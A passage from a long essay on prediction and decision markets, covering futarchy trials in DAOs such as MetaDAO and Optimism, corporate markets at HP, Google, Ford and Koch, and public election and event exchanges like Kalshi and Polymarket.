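In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a more limited version, in which about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone through are rejected at random. This never adopts a policy when market prices are against it. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be limited to the random cases, and in the unemployment example they would. If the random rejections are pooled with the ordinary ones, the "without" price rises only from 4.4% to about 4.6%, and the policy still looks harmful. If a separate market counts only random rejections, its price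 is 7.6%, against 6.6% for adopted policies, which gives the correct one-point benefit.

On average, this leaves unemployment 0.05 points higher per approved policy, which is a small loss for reliable evidence. However, the separate market would refund its traders 39 times in 40, and a minister would have to tell unemployed people that they had lost a jobs program to a random draw.

Changing the payouts can't replace randomness. Dynomight shows that if a low final price cancels all bets, no payout rule based on the purchase price, the final price and the outcome will make people bid what they believe. Two traders who agree about what happens when the bet goes ahead will pay the same for the contract even if they disagree about what happens when it doesn't, so the price can't reflect their disagreement. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that markets can pay out only on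 events people can observe. Alexander also says that AI forecasters, which don't need payouts, have so far been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people read them with the suspicion they would bring to any correlation.

### MetaDAO

No government has tried futarchy. Its real-world trials have been in DAOs, cryptocurrency groups whose members hold tokens and usually vote on how to spend a shared treasury. DAOs suit futarchy unusually well because the token's price is a ready-made measure of success and software can carry out the decision.

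The best known is MetaDAO, which began in 2023 on the Solana blockchain. Each proposal opens two markets in the group's token. Trades in the "pass" market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the "fail" market count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average "pass" price is higher than the average "fail" price by a set margin when trading ends. Alea Research notes that this covers only half of futarchy, since nobody votes on goals and the token price is the only measure of success.

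In one early test, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price. He put about $250,000 into pushing up the "pass" price, according to the founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed, which is how defenders of markets say manipulation should end. But this is a single case, told by someone with a stake in the system, and a subtler attempt that succeeded might look like an ordinary approval.

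*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a proposer can raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders, so people have to screen proposals first. Blockworks reports that any three of MetaDAO's six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals.

Trading on proposals was thin for a long time. It rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. One proposal that quarter let MetaDAO sell up to two million of its own tokens, which raised $10 million. The number of groups running on futarchy grew from two to eight, but Pine Analytics counts only projects that launched through MetaDAO. The six that launched that quarter raised $18.7 million, so they may have come for the fundraising and accepted the governance that went with it.

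Groups that already had another system have been more cautious. Jito and Drift, two established Solana projects, tried MetaDAO but also kept pages on a platform for ordinary token voting. In Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*, MetaDAO's founder admits to underestimating how hard the system would be to learn.

By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That averages about $2.3 million per DAO.

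### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, ran the most informative trial because it compared a market's choices with those of the network's usual Grants Council. In spring 2025, each picked five projects from the same 22 to receive grants of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The goal was to increase the projects' deposits on Optimism and related networks over 84 days. The company Butter ran the market with play money, but the best forecasters could win real tokens.

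Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organizers had thrown out 4,122 suspected bots. The market's five picks were:

| Project | Forecast increase in deposits | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 3rd |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top ten |
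| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top ten |

Deposits at the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than at the council's top five. Nearly all of that lead came from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market also chose the worst performer on either list. The two lists differed by only three picks, so one project could decide the contest.

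The five forecasts were far too high, adding up to $239 million when the actual increase was about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's favorite, added nothing. People had apparently confused deposits in the project with deposits of its token elsewhere. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated guesses, since nobody lost anything by being wrong. Butter nevertheless cited the contest in a later pitch as proof that its markets are "more accurate than alternatives."

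The council was also a questionable benchmark. One participant in its process complained that members were skilled at examining detailed plans but had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. The participant suggested random selection as a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

The question put to forecasters is a more serious problem for futarchy. They estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was going to add $50 million anyway would therefore rank above one that a grant would lift from zero to $10 million. The contest rewarded skill at predicting which projects would grow most, rather than where a grant would make a difference.

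The follow-up fits that suspicion. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the market's cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical prices, but only the fifth got a grant. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. Five funded projects are too few to rule out a real benefit.

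The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, ran a parallel trial in which forecasters deposited real money. According to the foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, its first market decided in July 2025 which of four lending projects would get $100,000, and two larger grants were to follow in August. The four projects also published their plans for the money, which addressed one of the complaints about Optimism's contest.

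### Conditional markets on the four tests

PAM's accuracy is unknown because it never took a public bet. Optimism's market was wrong about the size of the increase by a factor of nearly eight, yet it chose projects at least as well as a poorly informed committee. That is a weak result, but futarchy depends most on ranking options. More seriously, conditional prices may not measure the effect of a decision at all, and no trial has included the random decisions that would settle the question.

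The range of questions is tiny. Everyone can see token prices and deposits within weeks, but national welfare is harder to observe, and a law may take ten years to show its effects. That delay brings back the problem of slow payouts that held up bets on scientific theories.

Whether prediction markets have been used to guide policy has depended on who could object. The Pentagon dropped PAM in a day because nobody with power wanted to defend it. DAOs have kept their markets running for about three years, and the sums involved are growing but still small.

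These markets influence decisions more directly than any Delphi panel did. MetaDAO's software carries out what the prices favor, and Butter's markets directed real grants. Nobody has yet shown that the groups using these markets spend their money better than they would have by voting.

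## Prediction markets inside companies

Prediction markets should be easier to run in companies than in governments. Sales figures arrive within weeks, an employer can pay people to trade, and a manager who sees a worrying price can act on it without winning a vote. Hanson built what was probably the first corporate market in 1990, at the software startup Project Xanadu, where 18 people bet on questions such as whether anyone would develop cold fusion by 1991.

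James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* brought the idea to a wide business audience. Employees often know bad news that never reaches the top, because nobody wants to deliver it. A passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Markets at Google* describes a hypothetical salesman who learns that a new television will be a dud. He could profit by betting against it, and the chief executive could learn the news from the market price. CBS News' *Why Don't More Companies Use Prediction Markets?* called forecasts from these markets "remarkably accurate" and much better than product managers' official numbers. Ostrover, in *Employing Information Markets to Achieve Truly Collaborative Sales Forecasting*, told business forecasters that Hewlett-Packard and Eli Lilly were already using markets successfully.

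### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the California Institute of Technology ran twelve markets between 1996 and 1999. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes how they worked. One was on the size of a profit-sharing bonus, and the other eleven were on a product's sales in a given month, usually three months ahead.

The organizers divided the possible sales into eight to ten ranges and issued a contract for each range that paid $1 if sales landed in it. Suppose there were only three ranges, 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units, and their contracts traded at 10, 50 and 40 cents. Weighting the middle of each range by its contract's price in dollars gives a forecast of 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.4 × 250 = 180 units.

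Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market, most of them from marketing and finance. The organizers added about five people from HP's research laboratory who knew little or nothing about the product, so that the others would have someone to trade with. Each market ran for a week and was open at lunchtime and overnight, because managers didn't want trading to distract people from their work.

HP had an official forecast for eight of the twelve outcomes, and the market was closer in six of them. The official forecasts missed by an average of 22%, and the market's by 18–20%, depending on the method used to convert prices into a single number. Prices also favored the correct side of the official forecast all eight times, but six of the eight cases came from two weeks of trading, so they are far from independent.

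Sometimes the official forecast and the market's forecast were both badly wrong. For one product, HP expected to sell 1,838 units and the market's forecast was about 1,794, but actual sales were 1,152. The traders could look up HP's data, so they probably shared many of the official forecasters' mistakes.

The official forecast was also an awkward benchmark. HP used it to set quotas and pay, so it was never purely a best guess. But Chen and Plott heard that HP had more than once used the market's prices to prepare its official forecasts, which would have made the two more alike.

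Intel later tried a different betting mechanism for the same purpose. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports that the mechanism beat Intel's official sales forecast 59% of the time.

### Google, Ford and Koch

The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), analyzed trading at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. All three companies had started their markets on their own initiative. Bo Cowgill had helped create Google's market before becoming an economist, so he was not a disinterested observer, but the paper describes the markets' faults in detail.

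| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Forecast used for comparison | Ranges set by an in-house expert | Official weekly sales forecast | Ranges or thresholds set by an in-house expert |
| Market's average squared error, relative to that forecast | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

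Google opened its market to everyone and asked mostly about its own quarterly goals, such as the number of Gmail users or whether a product would launch on time. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to trade on weekly sales of six models and on which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch hand-picked its traders and asked about events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections.

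Ford offers the fairest comparison because its factories depend on the official sales forecast and the company takes it seriously. At Google and Koch, the rival forecast was only an expert's division of the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, which may have taken much less effort. But the Ford comparison covers only thirteen weeks, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

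Squared errors also make the improvement sound bigger than it is. A 26% lower squared error means the typical error was about 14% smaller. Ford's forecaster had information that the market's forecast didn't reflect. The combination of the two forecasts that best fit actual sales gave the market's a weight of 0.67 and the forecaster's 0.38, so Ford would have done better to use both than to replace one with the other.

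### Optimism and experience

In Google's internal prediction markets, employees were too optimistic about the company, mostly about whether projects would finish on schedule. In those markets, the price of the good outcome was roughly 24 percentage points too high after adjusting for other pricing errors. Markets on demand and product quality showed no clear optimism, and traders were too pessimistic in markets on outside news.

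People may have bet on their own projects to make them look good. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, and they tended to bet on success. But some of the optimism seems to have been sincere. Newly hired employees were especially hopeful. Prices for good outcomes also rose by 3 or 4 points when Google's shares had a good day, then fell back, which wouldn't happen if traders were just trying to impress their bosses.

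The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against it and made money, while people who kept losing tended to stop trading. Both trends made the prices more accurate, but they take time and require repeated questions.

Ford's markets on car features did not get that time. Traders overrated features that their colleagues felt lukewarm about, and prices were on average about 11 points too high. After two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the market's own final price instead of the focus groups' verdict. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think, and nobody could tell whether the traders were learning anything about customers.

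Koch's markets, which covered things its employees couldn't influence and had less reason to be proud of, were well calibrated from the start.

### What became of the markets

Over three years, about a fifth of Google's employees bet on its first prediction market, Prophit, for raffle prizes totaling $10,000 a quarter. A senior executive once told a company meeting that traders had been right to doubt that Google would fill a certain senior post, a goal it had missed for six quarters in a row. The executive claimed to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," then announced changes to the search, and Google filled the post that quarter.

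Dan Schwarz, who ran Google's second market, recounts the history of both in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Prophit's founders saw the internal version as a trial for a public product. American gambling law blocked this, so Google joined Yahoo and Microsoft in asking the federal regulator of futures trading to permit such markets. By the time the regulator considered the proposal, the 2008 financial crisis had made deregulation unpopular. The founders gradually left, and the last markets paid out in 2011. Cowgill wrote to the group the next year that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

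Schwarz first tried to do that at Google's sister company Waymo. The system would have pooled engineers' forecasts of how much each project would improve the safety of self-driving cars. One vice president agreed that it would help divisions share this information, but objected because the division wanted to restrict it.

Schwarz then launched a market called Gleangen at Google in April 2020, when employees badly wanted to know when offices would reopen. By late 2022 about 15,000 people had used it. Schwarz wrote and settled more than a thousand questions about Google's business while doing another job, and spent a weekend putting up flyers in office bathrooms. The project had no official staff for almost three years.

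It is hard to say exactly how many corporate prediction markets have survived, because companies announce their experiments more readily than they announce ending them. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, name 27 companies that had used prediction markets and conclude that most did so only briefly. None of the four best-documented markets, at HP, Google, Ford and Koch, lasted. HP's apparently stopped when the collaboration with university researchers ended. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that when economists celebrated the results from Google, Ford and Koch in 2015, Hanson pointed out that the companies had discontinued the markets.

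Gleangen was still running in August 2024, and the AI company Anthropic had recently started an internal market aimed at decision-makers. Meta employees were testing a play-money market in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026), but this looks like a product test, as Prophit was.

### Why accurate forecasts go unused

Hanson's explanation is that many managers would rather not have accurate forecasts. Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand* quotes a newspaper's summary of this view, that good predictions make executives and officials accountable in ways many of them don't want. A manager whose project fails can usually say that nobody saw it coming, but not if the market price had implied a 20% chance of success for months. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, Hanson (2007) noted that markets had greatly improved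 schedule forecasts at Microsoft but still attracted little interest.

The best evidence for this comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who knew of four companies where senior managers asked to shut down or limit a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle. The managers may have had more innocent reasons, though. They may already have known about the trouble and not wanted to demoralize everyone else. A price that reveals a coming failure can also count as inside information, which forces the company to restrict employees' share trading or warn its shareholders early. Google excluded advertising revenue from its market for this reason.

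Yagudin and colleagues point out that companies also buy software that predicts project schedules and which employees will quit. Managers might well prefer to stay vague on both subjects. This seems to count against Hanson's theory, but the theory can still hold because the software gives its forecast to the manager who bought it, whereas anyone in the market can see the price.

Reluctance to use prediction markets may also reinforce itself. Hanson argues in *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, that if few companies use markets, proposing one for your own project suggests that people are hiding something about it. If every project had a market, refusing one would look suspicious instead.

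The organization theorists Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations collect much more information than they use, because asking for reports is a way to show that they make decisions responsibly. This explains why organizations leave studies unread better than it explains why they abandon prediction markets. Running a market also makes a company look good, yet Google abandoned its market, Prophit, even though it had earned the company flattering press coverage.

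A better explanation for these cases is that official forecasts often serve purposes besides prediction. Schwarz offered to use Gleangen to improve the forecasts that guided Google's purchases of computers, power and land for data centers, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that it would be more accurate. But they had incentives to make the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, and the forecasts also helped settle which parts of Google got scarce computing power. HP's official forecast, which was tied to quotas and pay, was a similar bargain, and a more accurate number does not replace an agreement that several departments have already accepted.

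Market prices also don't explain the reasoning behind a forecast. In Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish say that people who pay for forecasts usually also want the reasoning and estimates of what would happen under different choices. Google's executive had to investigate why the hire kept failing, because the price only indicated that it would. But the lack of an explanation can't be the main obstacle everywhere. A factory planning next month's production mostly needs a number, and HP and Ford stopped using markets that supplied one.

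Choosing useful questions was hard. A third of Prophit's markets were just for fun, and Google kept its most confidential projects out. In 2022 Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, with questions such as whether Google would add one to Gmail by the following spring. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realized that executives would have wanted the same questions about Microsoft and OpenAI. Those questions would have been no harder to settle, and forecasts about competitors would not have embarrassed anyone at Google. Ford's sales markets covered questions that were both important and easy to settle, so poor questions explain Gleangen's missed opportunity better than they explain the general pattern.

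A market on a single question would cost $1,000 to $40,000 in staff time if, as Yagudin and colleagues suppose, 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spent one to four hours on it. Their rough estimate for all trading by Google's employees is $1.5 million, though they think it could be anywhere from $50,000 to $15 million. The benefit may be small, since a slightly better forecast often leads to the same decision. This is a good reason not to run markets on everything, but it doesn't explain the case of the data centers, where even a slight improvement would have paid for a great deal of trading. The company would have gained from that improvement, but the managers who had to change their routines would not.

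Whitaker and Mazlish's main explanation is a lack of natural demand to trade. Savers avoid prediction markets because the average trader can't gain, gamblers prefer quick and exciting bets, and professionals see little profit without savers or gamblers to trade against. They wrote before public exchanges took off. By September 2026, these exchanges were handling tens of billions of dollars in trades a month, according to *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026).

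The argument that too few people want to trade was always weaker inside a company, because an employer can create the demand. Koch offered its traders no reward except publicity for the most successful, yet 57 of the 58 people it invited took part, making an average of 220 trades each. Ford and Koch also used Hanson's market scoring rule, so nobody had to wait for someone to take the other side of a trade. Google's Gleangen struggled to attract bets on the company's core business, and HP's organizers wanted more traders than they got. These markets still produced useful forecasts when trading was thin, but it was harder to find managers who would use them than to find traders.

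### Were the trials too small or badly run?

Supporters can reply that nobody has given corporate markets a proper chance. HP ran twelve markets in three years, and Ford's best-known results come from thirteen weeks. Prophit's founders aimed at the public and courted users instead of decision-makers. Cowgill now thinks they should have sold it to managers as a service, with a lot of advice for each client. Schwarz blames Gleangen's slow progress mainly on failing to do this.

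Yagudin and colleagues add that the software was clumsy and that few employees had any practice with probabilities. They also argue that managers could drop a market that was working. A company sees the results of only a few big decisions, each with many causes, so even a method that improved decisions by a fifth might go unnoticed.

This reply has some force, but Koch's experience counts against it. Its market had a senior sponsor, nearly full participation and good calibration, and it ran for almost five years, but by Hanson's account the company still gave it up. Yagudin and colleagues also doubt that a very useful method could stay secret for long, since employees change jobs and would take it with them. After looking at the record, they advised their client, a lending company, against internal markets. They sell forecasts and so compete with such markets, but mwstory, who worked on the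 project that found the superforecasters, gives similar advice in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. mwstory also cites bureaucratic politics as one reason intelligence agencies haven't adopted these systems.

### Corporate markets on the four tests

Corporate markets were usually somewhat more accurate than the companies' existing forecasts. Those forecasts are a fair baseline in one sense, because the companies would otherwise have used them, but neither HP's researchers nor Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market with a simple survey of the same employees. In the replication studies, surveys provided most of the benefit at lower cost, and the same could be true inside companies.

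The evidence covers questions including sales, deadlines, product quality and commodity prices, mostly over weeks or months. There is least evidence on the decisions that matter most to a company, such as which products to build, partly because companies keep those decisions secret from most of the people who might trade.

The markets failed because companies made little use of them. The cases don't support a single explanation, but in several of them the people who would have had to act on the forecasts had little to gain from greater accuracy, and sometimes something to lose. The markets depended instead on an enthusiast or on visiting researchers, and tended to end when those people left. Early commercial expert systems had the same weakness.

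Evidence that these markets had any effect is mostly anecdotal. For example, a Google executive changed a search for a new colleague, and Ford said in 2011 that trading in its features market had led it to drop a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. Prices in Ford's market ran too high, so a low price was probably a reliable warning against a feature. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to get stronger evidence by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would get a market, then comparing how goals with and without one fared. They calculated that Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect.

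## Public markets on elections and events

Many economists expected public prediction markets, where anyone could trade and see the prices, to do the most good, but said American gambling law hindered them. Arrow, Sunder and colleagues (2007), in *Statement on Prediction Markets*, argued that these markets could substantially improve decisions in business and government. They expected markets to help companies choose investments, governments set fiscal and monetary policy, and both manage risks such as flu outbreaks and environmental disasters. The 25 signers included Hanson and the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman, and 22 of them published a version in *Science* in May 2008.

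They proposed fairly modest changes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, would allow small-stakes markets at universities and other nonprofit research bodies, at government agencies, and inside companies for their own staff. Each person could deposit up to perhaps $2,000 a year. The exchanges would be nonprofit and have no brokers. Contracts could cover any economically meaningful event, but presumably not sports results, and Congress would override state gambling laws for these markets only.

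Public markets have since grown enormous, on almost none of these terms.

### Iowa against the polls

The signers' main evidence came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which professors at the University of Iowa started in 1988. One kind of contract pays a cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate gets, so a price of 52 cents amounts to a forecast of 52%. In the presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, prices in the final week missed the two-party vote by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for Gallup's last poll. Five months before the election, prices missed by an average of about 5 points.

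Berg, Nelson and Rietz, in *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, compared prices on the Iowa market with 964 national polls from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and it did significantly better than the polls in all five elections when the vote was more than 100 days away. All three worked at the university that ran the market.

In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) objected that this comparison is unfair because a market price forecasts the result on election day, while a June poll measures how people would vote in June. Early leads tend to shrink, so a forecaster using a June poll should first discount the lead. If a candidate polls at 58% in June, and past campaigns suggest that about half of the margin above 50% will last, the forecast is 54%. The discount gets smaller as the election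 approaches. In a worked example on the blog Midas Oracle, the discount moves a candidate from 46.1% in the polls to a forecast of 46.8%. With this correction, the polls beat both Iowa's vote-share market and its market on who would win.

That is a problem for the theory behind these markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain in *Prediction Markets* (2004) that if a market is efficient, no combination of polls and other information can improve on its price as a forecast.

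Supporters reply that if polls are corrected, prices should be too. In the 2008 races, corrected polls from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight were slightly more accurate than raw prices on Intrade, an Irish exchange. But prices corrected for their own bias beat those polls, especially early in the campaign and in uncertain races.

Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, studied presidential betting from before scientific polling existed. The betting odds predicted elections surprisingly well, while modern market prices mostly follow the polls. Markets may therefore be most useful on questions that nobody polls.

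Later elections didn't settle the argument. Arpitrage's *How Prediction Markets Beat Polls* finds that in 2020 betting odds on individual states were well calibrated, whereas states that FiveThirtyEight gave the Democrats a 74% chance of winning were really toss-ups. But polls overstated Democratic support almost everywhere that year, so the fifty states amount to little more than one test. In the 2022 midterms, bettors overestimated the Republicans. The statistician Andrew Gelman lists possible reasons in *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), including bad luck, overreaction to the 2020 polling error, and bettors who get too much of their news from conservative media.

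The advantage of markets also looks small outside politics. *Prediction Without Markets* compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on football, baseball and films, and found the markets only slightly more accurate.

### Comparing exchanges in 2024

By the 2024 presidential election, Americans could bet on Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates; Polymarket, whose main exchange runs on cryptocurrency and is outside the CFTC's control; and PredictIt, a smaller site that began as an academic project. Bettors favored Donald Trump when the polls showed a toss-up, and after he won, many outlets, including Fortune (2025), praised their accuracy. But one election is very little evidence. If bettors give a candidate a 60% chance and pollsters give 50%, a win is only 1.2 times as likely under the bettors' forecast as under the pollsters'.

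Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* analyzed over 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. Prices were on the right side of 50% in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

Those figures make Polymarket look worse than it was. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered more bets on odd questions, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for question type, Kalshi and Polymarket were about equally accurate, though PredictIt was still ahead. The measure is also crude, because even if every price in a set of markets is 60% and perfectly calibrated, 40% of them will end up on the wrong side.

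Clinton and Huang's evidence on efficiency is more damaging. Contracts on the same event had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were only weakly related. A contract on Trump and one on Kamala Harris should have cost $1 together, but they didn't on 62 of the last 65 days. Some of these gaps may have been too small to cover a trader's fees. But opportunities for riskless profit were most common in the final two weeks, when the most people were watching and the gaps should have been closing.

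The best example of the theory working in 2024 was a French trader who paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbors would vote. The trader then bet heavily on Trump on Polymarket and made about $85 million. The prospect of profit had led the trader to gather information that nobody else had, which is what Hanson wanted markets to encourage. But one person's bets also had a large influence on a price that readers took for the judgment of a crowd.

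More trading doesn't reliably make prices more accurate. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but only about a quarter of markets lasted that long. In shorter markets, he found no significant relationship between trading and accuracy.

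### Long shots and distant events

Gamblers at racetracks tend to overpay for horses that are unlikely to win. If traders do the same, an event with a 1% chance might trade at 4 cents. *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market* (Berg and Rietz, 2019) tested for this long-shot bias and didn't find it in Iowa's prices, so it isn't inevitable. But when an event is far off, long shots can stay overpriced even if most traders know the prices are too high.

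Someone who wants to correct the 4-cent price has to buy the opposite contract for 96 cents, which will be worth 99 cents on average, a gain of about 3%. If the event is two years away, that is roughly 1.5% a year, and a government bond often pays more with no risk. So the trader leaves the price alone, and a newspaper reports a 4% chance even though almost no informed person believes it.

Larger pricing errors are more profitable to correct. A contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1 returns 20% on average, or about 9.5% a year over two years. The distortion is therefore worst at very low and very high prices. An exchange can reduce it by paying interest on stakes, but trading fees and the risk that the exchange will fail or misjudge the outcome still discourage traders from correcting small errors.

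*How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026) reports that traders had already put about $3.1 billion into contracts on the 2028 presidential race by early November 2026. A 3% price for a minor candidate in that race shouldn't be read as a measured probability.

### From Intrade to Kalshi

For a long time the law kept public markets either tiny or offshore. Iowa operated under a 1992 letter in which CFTC staff said they would not recommend action against it. Intrade, which operated from Ireland, took larger bets. In November 2012 the CFTC sued it for offering unapproved contracts to Americans, and Intrade closed its American customers' accounts. It stopped all trading in March 2013 after discovering possible financial irregularities.

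Kalshi got federal approval before it opened in July 2021. When the CFTC refused to let it offer contracts on control of Congress, Kalshi sued and won. Fortune (2024) reported that the win let users bet on outcomes ranging from Senate races to margins of victory. In 2025 Kalshi added sports, and the legal fight moved from the CFTC to the states, which license and tax sports betting.

Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are "swaps," a kind of financial contract under federal law, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply. By November 2026 three federal appeals courts had split two to one on the question, writes Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide, and Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, reports that 39 states have urged it to take the case. In late October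 Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC had sued Utah to protect the company from the state's gambling laws. Within a month Utah had moved to drop the charges, according to Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*

The economists of 2008 had also wanted federal law to override state law, but for small research markets, and they warned against rules that would permit gambling as well.

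### Where the money goes

Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) reports that combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that it reached $53 billion in July. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites a count of $123.6 billion for the whole industry in October by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi.

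These totals count each contract at the $1 it could pay out, whatever the trader paid for it. Someone who spends $50 on a thousand 5-cent contracts adds $1,000 to the total. Comparing these totals with the $14 billion a month that Americans bet with legal sportsbooks in 2025 is therefore misleading, because the sportsbook figure counts the money staked.

Between July 2024 and April 2026, sports made up 80% of trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics made up 4% and 32%. The sports share has probably risen since, because Kalshi had no sports markets for the first part of that period. On Sunday, September 13, 2026, American football alone accounted for 59% of prediction market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). All trading on the 2026 midterms came to $2.7 billion, roughly 2% of the industry's total for October.

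Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports on a survey in which nearly 80% of users said they had lost money. Investigators for the New York City Council found that young people and individual account holders lost disproportionately, and that some marketing aimed at young users was deceptive. Hanson's neutrino market had a foundation to pay for the information, but on the commercial exchanges amateur bettors pay for most of it.

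### Insiders, wording and threats

People who already know the outcome of an event can bet on it. In January 2026, shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a new Polymarket account placed about $30,000 in bets that he would lose power. It made more than $400,000. OpenAI fired an employee the same year for trading on prediction markets, as Schwarz mentions in Asterisk.

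Insider trading makes prices more accurate, and Hanson has argued for allowing it in some decision markets. But if a price jumps because somebody knows about a planned raid, the target can see the jump too. Honest traders who keep losing to insiders may also leave the market. Schwarz points out that many markets that seem to produce new knowledge only make private information public a little early.

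Some people change the outcome of a bet. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, read out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. The sums were small, and Armstrong treated it as a joke. The following month, someone made an unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine, which then showed a Russian advance on a town. Polymarket was using the map to settle bets about that town.

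Vague contract wording causes disputes even when nobody cheats. In mid-2025 Polymarket users traded more than $200 million in contracts on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Zelensky wore a matching black jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and many news outlets called it a suit. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a separate cryptocurrency, who can themselves have bets on the result. The voters decided it was not a suit.

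In March 2026 Polymarket bettors sent death threats to Emanuel Fabian, a *Times of Israel* reporter, to get him to change a story about an Iranian missile strike. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes threats against journalists as rare, and traders who exploit rules that don't match the ordinary meaning of a question as a bigger concern. Threats do seem to be less frequent, but a market that settles bets using news reports gives bettors a reason to pressure reporters, and that reason gets stronger as the stakes grow.

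Traders may also try to move a price to influence the people who read it. In the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices*, Berg and Rietz argue that false prices don't last, because other traders profit by correcting them. The price gaps of 2024 suggest that correction can be slow. Good Authority describes a scenario from the political scientist Andy Hall in which a candidate's odds surge in October 2028, CNN covers the surge around the clock, and nobody can tell whether a foreign government is behind it. Hall doesn't think manipulation is easy or that it would necessarily change votes. The more plausible harm is a dispute, during an already close election, over whether someone has rigged the odds.

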